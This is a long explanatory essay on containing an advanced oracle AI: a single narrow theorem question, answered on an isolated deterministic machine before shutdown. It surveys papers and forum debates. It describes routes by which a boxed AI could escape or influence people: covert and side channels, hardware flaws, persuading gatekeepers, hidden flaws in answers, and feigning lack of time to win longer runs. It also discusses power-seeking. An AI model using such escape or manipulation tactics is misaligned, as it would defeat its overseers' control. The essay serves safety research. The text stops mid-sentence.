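# Restricting an advanced AI to one narrow question answered after shutdown: what the design secures and what it leaves open

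## The design and the danger it is meant to remove

AI containment, often called boxing, means running an AI so that it can affect the rest of the world only through channels its makers have chosen. An oracle is an AI whose only permitted action is to answer questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum where people discuss AI risk, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In one particularly strict design that combines the two ideas, a powerful oracle runs on an isolated machine, receives one narrow problem, writes one answer and is shut down before anyone reads it. Supporters of such designs hope to get help from a system far more capable than any person without first establishing that its goals are good.

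### One run, in order

Suppose some mathematicians want a proof of a single theorem. They write the theorem in a formal language such as Coq or Lean, in which every statement has one exact meaning and an ordinary program can check a proof line by line. Their file contains the definitions the theorem needs and the statement to prove, with no names, no explanation of why the result matters and no request for advice.

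Operators copy the file onto a machine with no network connection and start the system. The box is the machine plus everything around it that keeps the system from affecting the world except through its answer. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper on how people might control such systems, lists physical precautions including a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), a concrete bunker, and high explosives that a willing gatekeeper could set off. It also favours "dumb" barriers such as walls over sophisticated ones such as advanced electronic locks, because a very intelligent system might outwit a lock but has no limbs with which to break down a wall.

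The system then computes for a fixed time, say ten hours. It cannot ask what a definition means or request an extension. At the end, the output folder either holds one file with a candidate proof or is empty. A timer cuts the power, and the operators erase the machine's memory before anyone opens the file.

People read the answer only after the AI is shut down because conversing with it is risky. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recounts experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and other people played its gatekeepers. Each gatekeeper would receive ten dollars for refusing to let the "AI" out, but Yudkowsky persuaded three of the five to release it. Five games for a small stake prove little about trained staff with a great deal to lose. Still, a persuader who can see how someone responds to one argument before choosing the next has an obvious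 advantage, and shutting the system down before anyone reads its answer removes that advantage.

### Why a system that answers questions might seek control

The worry concerns systems that pursue goals, meaning that they choose, among many possible actions, the one that best brings about some result. Say that training has left the theorem-prover with the goal of finding the proof and no other concern. More computing time, more machines, and assurance that nobody will switch it off at the tenth hour would each raise its chance of success. Control over the world outside the box would also help, as it would with almost any other goal. A system that gives people's interests no weight has no reason of its own to leave that control with them, even if it isn't hostile to anyone.

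LessWrong attributes an informal version of this argument to Yudkowsky. To form correct beliefs, a system must select them from a huge number of incorrect ones, so it already has a goal, and resources help it reach that goal. At the extreme, an oracle might find that it could answer a question more accurately by turning all matter outside its box into computing hardware, which would kill everyone.

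The argument shows that answering hard questions takes a search through many candidates, but not that the search must extend beyond the calculation to the machine, the operators and the power supply. A chess program, for example, examines enormous numbers of moves and has no tendency to acquire hardware. Luke Muehlhauser's taxonomy of oracles, which LessWrong summarises, distinguishes question-answerers with goals from systems that only compute outputs from inputs. The containment design is a precaution for people who have built a very capable system and cannot tell which kind it is.

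### Breakout and influence through the answer

The theorem run can go wrong in two quite different ways. The first is a breakout, in which the running system escapes the box by a route other than its permitted answer. This can happen even if nobody reads the proof file or makes a bad decision afterwards, because the fault lies in the machine or its surroundings.

The system can influence people through its answer even if the box holds perfectly. After it writes its file and is shut down, people read the file and may then act in ways that serve the system's aims or cause harm. For example, they might follow a recommendation in a comment beside the proof, or start another run with looser limits. Harm can also be unplanned, as when readers rely on a wrong result.

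Physical confinement protects only against escape. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* accepts that a well-designed physical box would block every escape route except manipulating people, and treats this as a real achievement. But it denies that boxing alone makes a superintelligent system safe. Such a system could supply brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off. The one-question design guards against economic dependence better than an oracle in daily use would, at least while people run it only once. The risk from hidden flaws depends heavily on what people ask for. A formal proof has little use beyond establishing its theorem, but people who receive a design for a drug or a piece of software will presumably make it or run it.

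### Where the design comes from

The underlying problem predates the worry about superintelligence. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to confine an arbitrary program so that it can pass information only to its caller. In *The AI containment problem*, Roman Yampolskiy adopts Lampson's distinction between legitimate channels, which designers build for communication, such as a text terminal, and covert channels, which they neither intend nor foresee. In the theorem run, the proof file is a legitimate channel, and the AI can use it to exert influence through its answer, but a breakout has to use a covert channel.

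In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a much more ambitious kind of confinement: creating advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak. He called this ideal a "leakproof singularity", the singularity being a rapid succession of ever more intelligent machines. He concluded that the ideal was impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI is useful to people only if it affects them, and information leaves the simulated world as soon as they look at it. The AI's makers must also keep information from getting in, because a system that understands human psychology could behave in ways that lead its observers to release it. Some information will get in regardless, since people designed the simulated world and an intelligent inhabitant can draw inferences from the design.

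Chalmers concluded that a system far beyond human intelligence would almost certainly escape if it wanted to. But he thought that in the early stages, limiting communication and input might at least give people time to observe such systems without handing them control. Allowing only one question and one answer is roughly as close to the leakproof ideal as a useful system can get.

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) sets out to formalize the problem Chalmers posed and proposes a protocol for more secure confinement. He claims only that the protocol might delay the harm while letting people benefit from a superintelligence. He considers long-term secure confinement unlikely and hopes to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

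Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom conclude in their long study of oracles, *Thinking inside the box* (2012), that restricting an AI to answering questions may reduce the danger but does not remove it. The shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives a reason to expect that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe AI that acts freely. Libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists would each want a free-acting AI to have their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

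Muehlhauser's taxonomy supports the opposite conclusion. An oracle with goals still has an input and an output, and if it can change the world profoundly through them, it is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human ones. Building a safe oracle would then be as hard as building any other safe AI. The two positions differ mainly over how much a system can accomplish by answering questions. Someone who restricts an oracle to one question and one answer assumes that the channel can be made so small that the oracle's goals matter much less.

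The companion paper also ranks three supplementary precautions by usefulness, and the ranking is awkward for this design. Resetting the system after each run comes first because it prevents some long-term plans from forming. Running the system inside nested virtual machines comes second. Limiting the input comes last because, the paper argues, a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from any question.

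### Two proposals close to the design

Two posts on the LessWrong forum come nearer to the one-question run than the academic papers do. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, which a user called jacobt published in 2012, describes a program for problems whose answers a computer can check efficiently. Proof search is among the examples, along with protein folding and writing software to a specification. An automatic scorer gives each answer a mark s between 0 and 1, then subtracts a penalty for time, so that the program's result is

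s − r × t

where t is the number of steps it used and r is the penalty per step. Since s can never exceed 1, a program that has used 1/r steps has nothing left to gain, and the framework cuts it off there. With r at one millionth, that means a million steps.

The program also tries to improve its own code. It may replace itself with a new version only if that version scores better on a fixed set of sample problems, after a deduction for complexity that discourages memorised answers. If a round brings no improvement, the framework halves r, which doubles the time allowed for the next attempt.

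The author explicitly distinguishes this design from schemes for boxing an AI that already exists and may be unfriendly. Safety is supposed to come from short-sightedness. Every change to the program must improve its score immediately, so a strategy of giving up some performance now for power later should never take hold. As a second defence, the machine stays disconnected until it has produced its answer, in case an error in the scoring rewards the program for interfering with things outside its task. The author expects at worst a bad answer and never an underhanded one. That is a strong conclusion to draw from how the program was selected, because a program could in principle score well at every step for more than one reason. The author's largest worry is that people will use a powerful optimizer to design weapons, which isolating the machine does not prevent if the people asking the question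 mean harm.

The other post, *What can go wrong with the following protocol for AI containment?* (2016), describes a simulated world similar to an online fantasy game, in which each inhabitant is a neural network about as complex as a human brain. Food is scarce, but numbered pebbles wash up on the shore, and anyone who lays out the correct prime factors of a number gets enough food to feed a village for a year. The numbers grow longer over time. After a few million simulated years, the inhabitants may well have found a fast way to factor large numbers, if one exists, without being told anything about the people who wanted it.

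In the original version, people would then examine the records of the finished world. A commenter objected that the inhabitants might pretend to have run out of time, or introduce subtle errors into their method, to get the investigators to run the simulation again for longer. Another replied that ending the run first is still a real barrier, because the inhabitants would have to persuade people without being able to respond to anything those people said. The proposer then restricted the scheme to one differential equation, which people choose before the run. Afterwards, software destroys every record except a written solution to that equation. An automatic checker tests the solution, and people see it only if it is correct.

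One critic accepted that this works if the implementation is sound and an ordinary program can check the answer. The theorem run meets the second condition. The same critic doubted that the inhabitants would stay ignorant, because they could infer that intelligent beings in the real universe had chosen to simulate their particular world. The proposer conceded the point. The design also raises a moral problem if the inhabitants are conscious. Chalmers thought that switching off a simulation of conscious systems would be a form of genocide. The proposer held that a hard existence is no worse than never existing, which several commenters disputed.

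### The case in four premises

With the theorem run in view, the argument for the design comes down to four claims:

1. The system does not know whom it is dealing with.
2. It cannot act during the run.
3. It cannot gain from what happens after the run.
4. One short answer can do little.

The claim that the system cannot act during the run is the defence against breakout. The other three claims mostly concern influence through the answer. A system that doesn't know who its readers are will find it hard to write something that steers them in a chosen direction. If it has nothing to gain after shutdown, it also has no motive to try. If it tries anyway, keeping the answer short limits how much it can influence them.

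Some designs reinforce one safety claim in particular. A counterfactual oracle earns reward only in runs whose answers no person reads, which is meant to remove any motive to manipulate readers. A low-bandwidth oracle must pick its answer from a short list fixed in advance, which limits what the answer can communicate.

The claims overlap, which is part of the design's appeal. If the system really gains nothing after the run, it could know a good deal about its readers without deliberately doing harm. A system with a goal about the outside world is more troubling, because that goal can shape the file before the power is cut. Safety then depends on the system's ignorance and on the answer being short.

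One very capable system could make several of the four claims fail at once, because the same ability that lets it infer a lot from a theorem would probably also help it find flaws in the machine and do more with a short answer. The claims therefore shouldn't be treated as independent safeguards whose chances of failure can be multiplied together. Each needs a separate test against the most capable system that anyone proposes to run. The claim of ignorance is open to doubt even before the computation starts, because the operators have to give the system a question, and the question itself contains information.

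## What a single question reveals about the people who ask it

The file in the theorem run names nobody, but someone had a reason to write it and chose one of many ways to do so, and a capable system could use this to infer things about its author. Walls and metal cages do not prevent this, because the operators deliberately give the system the file. The claim that the system does not know whom it is dealing with therefore depends on how much it can infer.

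### How a question shifts the odds

Reasoning from evidence back to its causes has a standard form called Bayesian updating, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes. Take two descriptions of the world, A and B. The system begins with some odds between them. When a question arrives, it multiplies those odds by how much likelier the question is in A than in B:

odds after = odds before × P(question | A) / P(question | B)

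Here P(question | A) is the probability that this exact question would arrive if A were true.

Suppose that in world A, someone chose the theorem because they wanted a proof, while in world B, a process strings logical symbols together at random, obeying only the grammar of the language. The system initially considers B a thousand times likelier. A random process would almost never produce a statement that is tidy, hard to prove and built on definitions that fit together, so say that the theorem is a billion times likelier in A. The odds then become a million to one in favour of A. These numbers are invented, but only very lopsided starting odds could outweigh evidence that strong.

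The same theorem changes most other beliefs much less. Suppose it concerns distances between strings of ones and zeros, which matter to engineers who design error-correcting codes. The system initially puts the odds at ten to one that the asker is a pure mathematician rather than such an engineer. If the engineer is five times more likely to pick this theorem, the odds fall to two to one, and the engineer's probability rises from about 9% to about 33%. If patient and impatient people would send the theorem equally often, it provides no evidence about the asker's patience.

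In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that this kind of learning has limits. A message cannot hold more information than the length of its most compressed version, since repetition adds nothing. Each bit, or answer to one yes-or-no question, can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability on average. For example, a signal that occurs in only one world in a thousand rules out the other 999 when it arrives, but its usual absence rules out almost nothing.

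The last limit concerns relevance. A message contains no information about a fact with which it is completely uncorrelated. In the notation of information theory, where Q is the question and F is some fact about the outside world,

I(Q; F) ≤ H(Q)

H(Q) is roughly the average length, in bits, of a question after the best possible compression, and I(Q; F) is how much the question reveals about F on average. If each question is equally likely under every version of F, I(Q; F) is zero, however long the question is. People who design inputs to be uninformative try to bring I(Q; F) as close to zero as they can.

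### Counting the bits

A theorem statement of 300 characters, stored at eight bits per character, takes up 2,400 bits. Formal statements repeat the same few symbols and words, so a good compression program might reduce this to two bits per character, or 600 bits. Singling out one person among the eight billion alive takes only 33 bits, because 33 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, cases. Even the compressed theorem would contain about eighteen times that many bits.

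The comparison is weak evidence that the theorem would reveal its author. A record of 300 die rolls holds about 775 bits, more than the theorem does, but nobody could work out from it who rolled the die. Most of the theorem's 600 bits likewise specify which theorem it is, and they help identify the author only to the extent that different authors would have written different things.

The 33-bit figure also depends on having a list of people. Suppose 50,000 people in the world could have written this file in Lean. Someone who knows that gains about 17 of the 33 bits just by recognising the language. A system with no information about Lean or people gains none of them. It would first have to work out that there is a population to pick from.

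### The clues in a bare theorem

Even a carefully stripped file reflects choices that somebody made:

- Notation. Numerals in base ten are weak evidence that the author's species counts on ten fingers. Proof languages use abbreviated English words for common definitions, and the names of variables and the order of assumptions reflect their author's habits.
- Choice of axioms. Mathematicians can build the same subject on different foundations. Some of these allow a proof that an object exists without any method for finding it, and others don't. An author who adds an axiom to permit such proofs probably cares more about whether the result is true than about how to compute anything from it.
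- Difficulty. People rarely go to this much trouble for a proof they could easily find themselves. They understand enough to state the theorem but apparently not enough to prove it, which roughly locates their ability. A system that finds the proof within a minute also learns how far ahead of them it is.
- Why they wanted this theorem. Infinitely many statements are true, and nearly all of them are dull. A theorem about fluid flow or factoring large numbers hints at a practical use. One with no application suggests people who do mathematics for its own sake.
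- That anyone asked at all. Somebody lacks an answer, thinks this machine might provide it, and has enough control over the machine to start it.

How much the system can learn from each clue depends on what it already knows. Without any knowledge of English, it can notice that certain strings recur but has no reason to think they are words from a spoken language. A system trained on human writing can infer far more, and researchers have tested how much.

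### A message from the stars

In *That Alien Message*, humans take the place of the boxed AI, and the aliens outside are the operators. The humans in the story have an average IQ of 140 on today's scale. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, timed so that people on Earth see one star change about every second. People record the changes as ones and zeros. The bits fall into groups of 32, and the pattern roughly repeats after every 512 groups. The changes stop after 256 such rows, so the first picture contains 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits and takes about a month and a half to arrive.

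Earth's scientists then have ten years to study it. To guard against theories that merely fit the data after the fact, they show talented students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Two theories do well. One treats the grid as a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to favour the five-dimensional space. The third picture forces a major revision of the physics, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected.

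Much later, the aliens start trying to teach the humans a word for "rock". The humans conclude that their makers are powerful but slow-witted, work out how such creatures might have evolved, and plan how to persuade them. They get out within three days of the start of the message, as the aliens measure time.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using the available evidence efficiently. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, an imaginary procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and revises those weights after each observation. No real machine can carry it out, but Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could get far closer to it than people do, and that one watching a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. It takes at least three frames to show acceleration,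 because two give a speed and the third shows whether it has changed. Yudkowsky adds that the theory might not be the leading hypothesis by then, and that a single frame might be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass.

A story can show that a chain of inferences is coherent, but not that a real system would complete it. This story also threatens the one-question design less than its reputation suggests. After more than four million bits and ten years of work by a brilliant civilisation, the humans still have two rival theories of what they are looking at and know almost nothing about who sent it. They learn the aliens' psychology only after millennia of further pictures, some intended as language lessons, and they can persuade nobody until the aliens tell them how to reply. A compressed theorem has about one seven-thousandth as many bits as the first picture, and no further data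 follows it.

One commenter pointed out that the story's humans can decode the grids only because they grew up in a rich world of objects, other minds and established science. An intelligence that had experienced only the flickering stars would have nothing to compare them with. Another replied that an AI able to read the internet could draw on all of humanity's accumulated knowledge, so the analogy roughly holds for it. The system's prior learning may therefore matter more than its skill at analysing the question.

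### Where do the theorems come from?

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed something much closer to the theorem run in an online conversation in September 2021. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, imagined training a system only on theorems, perhaps with a second system that sets it problems. He expected that it could become far better than any human mathematician without acquiring goals about the outside world. He also thought a system might solve scientific problems with very little self-awareness, meaning knowledge that it is an AI or that people are training it.

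Yudkowsky replied that any reasoner doing science has to infer the causes of what it observes, and that the same habit appears in how people do mathematics and is "possibly inextricable from math in general". Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Even if the system never encounters a blue car, driving one is so close to what it already does that it effectively has the ability. Training can similarly produce a system that is very close to modeling its own situation. The system might then start doing so by accident, especially if that helped even slightly with its assigned problems.

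Knowing where a theorem came from would probably help a prover slightly. Students know that an exam question has an answer they can reach with the methods taught in the course. A prover that realised people choose its theorems could likewise guess that the theorems are probably true, that their proofs are probably of manageable length, and that certain techniques are worth trying first. Training that rewards successful proofs would then also slightly reward the habit of thinking about whoever sets the problems.

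Ngo doubted that this would happen by accident. Living things model themselves because evolution strongly favored it, and Ngo thought a system was fairly unlikely to develop the ability without similar pressure. Ngo also saw a great difference between what a body sees and hears as it moves through the world and a file of particle collider results. A theorem is even further from bodily experience.

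In a later exchange, someone described how this worry would apply to a theorem prover trained to superintelligence. Such a system might try to work out where its theorems come from and why it was given these ones. The selection would contain many hints about the process behind it, from which the system might infer that it is an AI in training on Earth. Yudkowsky replied that this would depend on how powerful the system was and how people had built it, and "wouldn't be surprised" by a far superhuman prover that did not generalise beyond theorems.

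Yudkowsky's concession assumed that people would ask for traditional pure mathematics, and would not use the prover to speed up calculations about the real world, such as working out what a language model would say. People can phrase many practical problems as theorems. A request to prove that a program produces a certain output could be short and formal even if the program contains a detailed model of a city or a person. Operators who want an ignorant system have to check what their formal statement is about as well as how long it is.

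A collection of theorems holds far more evidence than any one of them. A single theorem about prime numbers could come from almost anybody, but a million theorems that cluster in a few subjects, share a library of definitions and get harder as the prover improves would point to a process that monitors the prover's progress. At 600 bits each, those theorems would contain 600 million bits. The design limits the operators to one question per run, but a prover good enough to be useful has almost certainly processed a huge number of theorems before that run begins.

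### The apple and the rock

In 2023 titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, published a detailed attack on the falling-apple claim. titotal grants that the first few images would teach a superintelligence a great deal. One image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. A second, in which the apple has turned slightly, might show that solid three-dimensional objects exist, and a third would show that objects can speed up. But the returns then diminish rapidly, and the twenty-first frame adds very little to the first twenty. Higher resolution also doesn't help if the camera captures no light, so a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on is no better than one taken the same way with a toy camera.

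The images would not contain usable evidence of gravity as Newton described it, for example. His theory holds that all masses attract one another. Between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the attraction is about two trillionths of a newton, and titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple roughly ten billion times as hard. On a webcam, two falling apples move downwards side by side and do not visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton. To keep the theory, the system would have to suppose that an object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple lies out of view. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. Physicists measured the attraction between ordinary objects only by building special equipment that shut out every other influence.

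General relativity is even harder to infer, because its predictions differ from Newton's only in tiny effects such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. titotal then reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and grass came from computer graphics projects whose code included neither theory of gravity. No amount of intelligence could infer either theory from those pictures.

Some readers replied that titotal had attacked a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. titotal took the passage to mean that the system would rate Newton's theory very probable and general relativity reasonably probable, whereas Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses the system would consider. Others argued that for a mind skilled in advanced geometry, general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory, so evidence for one would support the other equally. titotal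 found this hard to believe of a system given only three pictures and none of the other physics that led Einstein to the theory.

titotal has the better of the argument about confident deduction, and Yudkowsky's more modest wording survives largely because it asks for so little. A system that can generate every simple theory will have general relativity somewhere on its list, along with a vast number of wrong ones. If it has only one answer in which to act on what it believes, a correct theory buried in a long list isn't much use to it.

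Titotal's reveal that the images are computer graphics also has an unintended effect. A fake apple is poor evidence about gravity but strong evidence that someone makes pictures. One reader made roughly this point, arguing that any good theory of the images must explain why an intelligent being produced them and showed them to the system. This applies even more to theorems. They would be true in any world, so the system can learn about the outside only from the fact that someone chose this one and wrote it down.

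A commenter called Nick had made a related objection beneath *That Alien Message* in 2008. Nick argued that an AI could not deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock because any number of alien species could have made the same video. More bits would not help, in Nick's view, because the video was not correlated with human psychology. Another commenter, Marcello, took five minutes to list what the video might show: the strength of gravity, the thickness of the air, the composition of the rock and the light source, the design of the camera, the colours its makers see, and their use of sight rather than sonar. Marcello thought the AI could learn a lot about human psychology from these facts.

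Nick granted that the clues would narrow the possibilities, but said that they "still radically underdetermine manipulation strategies". Many kinds of mind could evolve among creatures that breathe oxygen and see three colours. The argument would fail if evolution nearly always produced similar minds under similar conditions, which Nick thought possible. Otherwise it seems right, and it also applies to the theorem, although a theorem probably reveals more about how its authors think and less about their planet than a video of a falling rock does. The rock falls the same way whoever films it, but a formal statement consists entirely of somebody's choices. Even so, the theorem reveals almost nothing about what frightens its authors or whom they trust.

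### What computation and experiment add

A message can contain information that its reader has no practical way to extract. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked on AI at Amazon and Google Brain, distinguishes what follows from the data in principle from what anyone could actually work out. If a man says that he has three siblings, the first male and the second female, the sex of the third doesn't follow from this, so no intelligence could work it out. A well-encrypted message may completely determine the original text, but cryptography is useful only because recovering that text without the key would take an impossible amount of work.

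Solomonoff's ideal is far out of reach. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe could test one computer program every nanosecond for 100 billion years, together they would test about 3 × 10¹⁰⁷ programs, enough to try every program up to 44 bytes long. That is less than a line of text, and a program describing a world with people in it would presumably be much longer.

But capable reasoners don't try every possibility. The essay's example of an intractable problem is finding the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities, which is hopeless for anyone who checks every route. Mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities, using methods that rule out most routes without examining them. So the calculation excludes learning by brute force, but it doesn't show how far a system could get with good shortcuts.

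*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that the shortcuts an intelligent system uses to solve new problems quickly are patterns that it learned earlier or that its designers built in. The author concludes that a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is a mathematical impossibility. The essay does not prove a claim that strong, and a narrow prover might know an immense amount of mathematics and nothing else. Still, the argument undercuts the idea that a blank mind could deduce physics from three pictures. It also gives reason to doubt that operators could have a broadly superintelligent system that knows nothing about them.

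A shortage of experiments would hold back even a very knowledgeable system. Engineers who want to understand an unfamiliar type of file change one setting in the program that writes it, look at which bytes change, and discard the theories that predicted something else. Without such experiments, they can often see that a file has a regular structure but not what its numbers stand for. The prover can run as many mathematical experiments as its ten hours allow, but it can't test theories about its readers, so if two theories of who they are fit the theorem equally well at the start of the run, they will fit it equally well at the end.

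### How far one theorem gets

One narrow question is probably enough for a system to infer that an outside world exists, provided the system thinks about the causes of its input at all. The file is overwhelmingly more likely if somebody wrote it than if nobody did, and all the clues suggest that somebody did. Michael Cohen and co-authors, who have proposed a design in which the operator sits in a sealed room with the machine, also expect an advanced agent to infer that there is an outside world. An operator who needs the system to believe that nothing exists beyond its box is relying on it to be incurious or not very capable. A prover that never generalises beyond theorems would be incurious in this sense. Yudkowsky's concession allows for such a prover, but operators would need evidence that they had one.

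A system would find it much harder to work out what the inhabitants of that outside world are like. From the theorem alone, it could form a fair idea of how much mathematics they know and a weaker idea of what they want the theorem for. It might guess from the use of a formal language that they want to check the proof mechanically, perhaps because they don't trust whoever supplies it. It would learn almost nothing about their bodies, history or politics, since many different kinds of creature could have written the same 300 characters.

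A system that already knows a lot about human beings only has to recognise which familiar situation it is in, without working out from scratch what humans are like. The theorem's few hundred bits are ample for that. A Lean file about error-correcting codes would immediately suggest a certain kind of researcher, working in a certain decade, with familiar colleagues and habits. Keeping the question short provides very little protection against such a system, because nearly all of its knowledge about its readers predates the question.

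To influence a reader in a chosen direction, a system also needs to know what the person believes, what they want, and what they would do after reading one sentence rather than another. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that even unlimited intelligence could predict the behaviour of a human brain only up to a point. That is somewhat reassuring, although advertisers and con artists influence people every day without predicting their brains in detail. The lack of correlation that Nick described is a better reason for confidence. A prover that knows only the theorem would have no basis for preferring one persuasive message to another, and probably no language in which to write it.

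But some forms of influence require much less knowledge, because they would work on almost anyone who wanted the proof. A system needs no theory of human psychology to guess that people who went to the trouble of asking will be disappointed by an empty folder, and that some of them will run the system again for longer.

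## Neutral inputs and a sealed, deterministic machine

The operators choose to give the system the question, but other information might reach it by accident, for example if it could read a clock or notice another program slowing the machine down. Security engineers call such unintended routes side channels and usually advise assuming that some always exist. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who posts as davidad, argued in *Side-channels* (2022) that this advice holds only for outward leaks, in which an effect or signal leaves the box by a route other than the permitted answer. He considered these very hard to prevent, but argued that careful operators can prevent inward leaks, in which information about the outside world reaches the system by an unintended route.

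Davidad claims that an AI built for one kind of task would learn no particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry if its developers met two conditions. First, they would have to train it only on neutral inputs, which are inputs that would be equally likely in worlds that differ in the facts the developers want to hide. Second, they would have to run it deterministically, so that its results depend only on the program and its stated inputs. Davidad thinks that neither happens by default and urges people at AI companies to push for both, or for one if they can't get both.

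### Inputs that fit more than one world

To test whether an input is neutral, davidad imagines an alternate universe where octopus minds made of organosilicon built the AI. Atoms there obey the Bohr model, an early theory in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits. Call our world H and the octopus world O. An input x is neutral between them if

P(x | H) = P(x | O)

Bayesian updating then multiplies the system's odds by 1. If it began with odds of one to four that humans built it, the odds are still one to four after it has studied x. Greater intelligence would not change this, because x contains no evidence about whether humans built it. But neutrality only prevents learning, so a system that already knew about humans would still know about them.

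The equality has to hold for everything the system receives, taken together. Suppose a million independent inputs are each 0.001% more likely in our world than in the octopus world. No single input would noticeably change the odds, but 1.00001 multiplied by itself a million times is about 22,000. Odds of one to four would therefore become roughly 5,500 to one in favour of humans.

Four kinds of input show how far tasks differ:

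| Input | What it reveals | Would the octopuses use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Games of Go that the system plays against itself | The rules and the size of the board | Possibly, if they have a similar game |
| Simulated solid objects with random shapes | Newton's laws of motion | Quite possibly, if large objects move the same way in their universe |
| A theorem in a formal language | Its authors' interests, axioms and notation | The theorem perhaps, but almost certainly not the same file |
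| The chemical sequence of a protein, with a request for its folded shape | What life on Earth is made of | Almost certainly not |

Davidad considers Go the model case, and suggests this may be one reason people tend to feel that even an arbitrarily strong AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, would not kill them. The system generates every game from the rules, so it can learn no more about the outside world from a billion games than from the rules themselves. The rules are an input too, and the octopuses might prefer a different board, but the rules fit in a few sentences.

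davidad also gives the simulator as an example, and accepts its greater risk because it would be more useful in engineering. The random shapes are important because a simulator full of chairs and door handles would reveal a good deal about the bodies of the people who use them.

Operators could hide some of the author's habits by replacing every name in the theorem with a number and putting the assumptions in a standard order, but the choice of theorem would still be visible. Nothing similar would work for the protein, because the task is about the biochemistry that davidad wants to conceal. A protein problem might still be neutral about other facts, such as which of two laboratories sent it. Anyone who calls an input neutral therefore has to say which facts it is neutral about, and many useful tasks will not be neutral about the facts that matter most. Davidad notes that the builders of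 large training collections such as Common Crawl, a set of pages copied from the web, took no care to make their data neutral.

### Why a correct calculation cannot tell where it runs

A deterministic program works through a fixed series of states. The starting state s₀ contains the program and its input, and a fixed rule g produces each state from the one before:

s₁ = g(s₀), s₂ = g(s₁), s₃ = g(s₂), and so on

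Any machine that applies the rule correctly passes through the same states, whether it is in London, Lima or the octopuses' laboratory. The system's beliefs are part of those states. If it concluded after a billion steps that it was in London, it would reach the same conclusion in Lima and be wrong. It can therefore be right about its location only by luck, or because the program and the input already contained evidence.

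Davidad adds that the same calculation is presumably taking place in many parts of the multiverse, and that only its inputs narrow down which part the system is in. He is unsure whether the system could even infer that its operators have a certain amount of computing power, since they could have unknown shortcuts or fake the results of steps that require a lot of computation.

To get this protection, operators have to remove everything that could make two runs differ. The system must have no access to clocks, networks or physical sources of randomness. A program that needs random-looking numbers can compute them from a fixed starting number, which counts as part of its input. The theorem run should also stop after a fixed number of steps, as in jacobt's proposal. If a timer cuts the power after ten hours instead, a faster machine gets further and may produce a different answer.

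Davidad acknowledges that ordinary software for isolating programs does not provide full determinism. Blockchains do, because many separate computers have to run the same program and agree on the result. AI systems are harder to make deterministic because they spread their calculations over many graphics chips (GPUs), which may finish in an unpredictable order. One commenter thought this need for parallel computing probably ruled out determinism. Davidad replied that developers can make the chips wait for one another, and that large training runs already avoid much of the unpredictability for other reasons. Davidad thinks a laboratory that cared could do this without running noticeably slower than the best current practice.

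### Rounding, flawed chips and cosmic rays

A commenter objected that even deterministic code can reveal what kind of computer it runs on. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digit of the sum. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If eight processor cores each add up an eighth of a long list, the rounding in the total is a clue to how the work was divided.

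Davidad expected many of these features to be common across the multiverse. Human manufacturers moved from the ten-digit decimal numbers of early machines such as ENIAC to binary, which suggests that binary is a natural choice rather than a local habit. Davidad guessed that at least 10% of alien computers would share our special format for numbers very close to zero. Operators should filter out details that vary between manufacturers. The commenter answered that every small decision about a number format reveals a few more bits. The system would need very little information to guess how its machine works if all aliens used one standard design, and it could learn a fair amount from the number format if their designs varied widely.

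These hints do not refute the argument about determinism, because the rounding rules are part of the calculation, and octopuses who copied it faithfully would get the same last digits. But the hints show that the program is an input written by people, and that operators have to ask how neutral it is. A system could learn nothing about human psychology from rounding, so rounding would hardly help it influence its readers. Knowledge of the hardware would be more useful to a system attempting a breakout.

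Hardware flaws are a more serious problem, because the argument covers only calculations that the machine carries out correctly. The commenter β-redex pointed out that some known processor flaws let a confined program learn about data outside its confinement. Davidad replied that such attacks need a clock or something else that varies between runs, and that operators can remove these. β-redex found this reply rather circular. Removing all unpredictability would work, but an undiscovered flaw might supply a crude clock after operators had removed the obvious ones. β-redex seems right. Davidad also granted that no engineering is absolutely free of faults, and the remaining question is how much information the faults could carry.

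For memory errors, davidad made an estimate. Cosmic rays and failing parts occasionally change a stored bit, and a program could in principle notice. Davidad took a rate of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours from a US government study of large computing clusters, and put the training of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, at 1 to 3 million device-hours. The expected number of faults lies between

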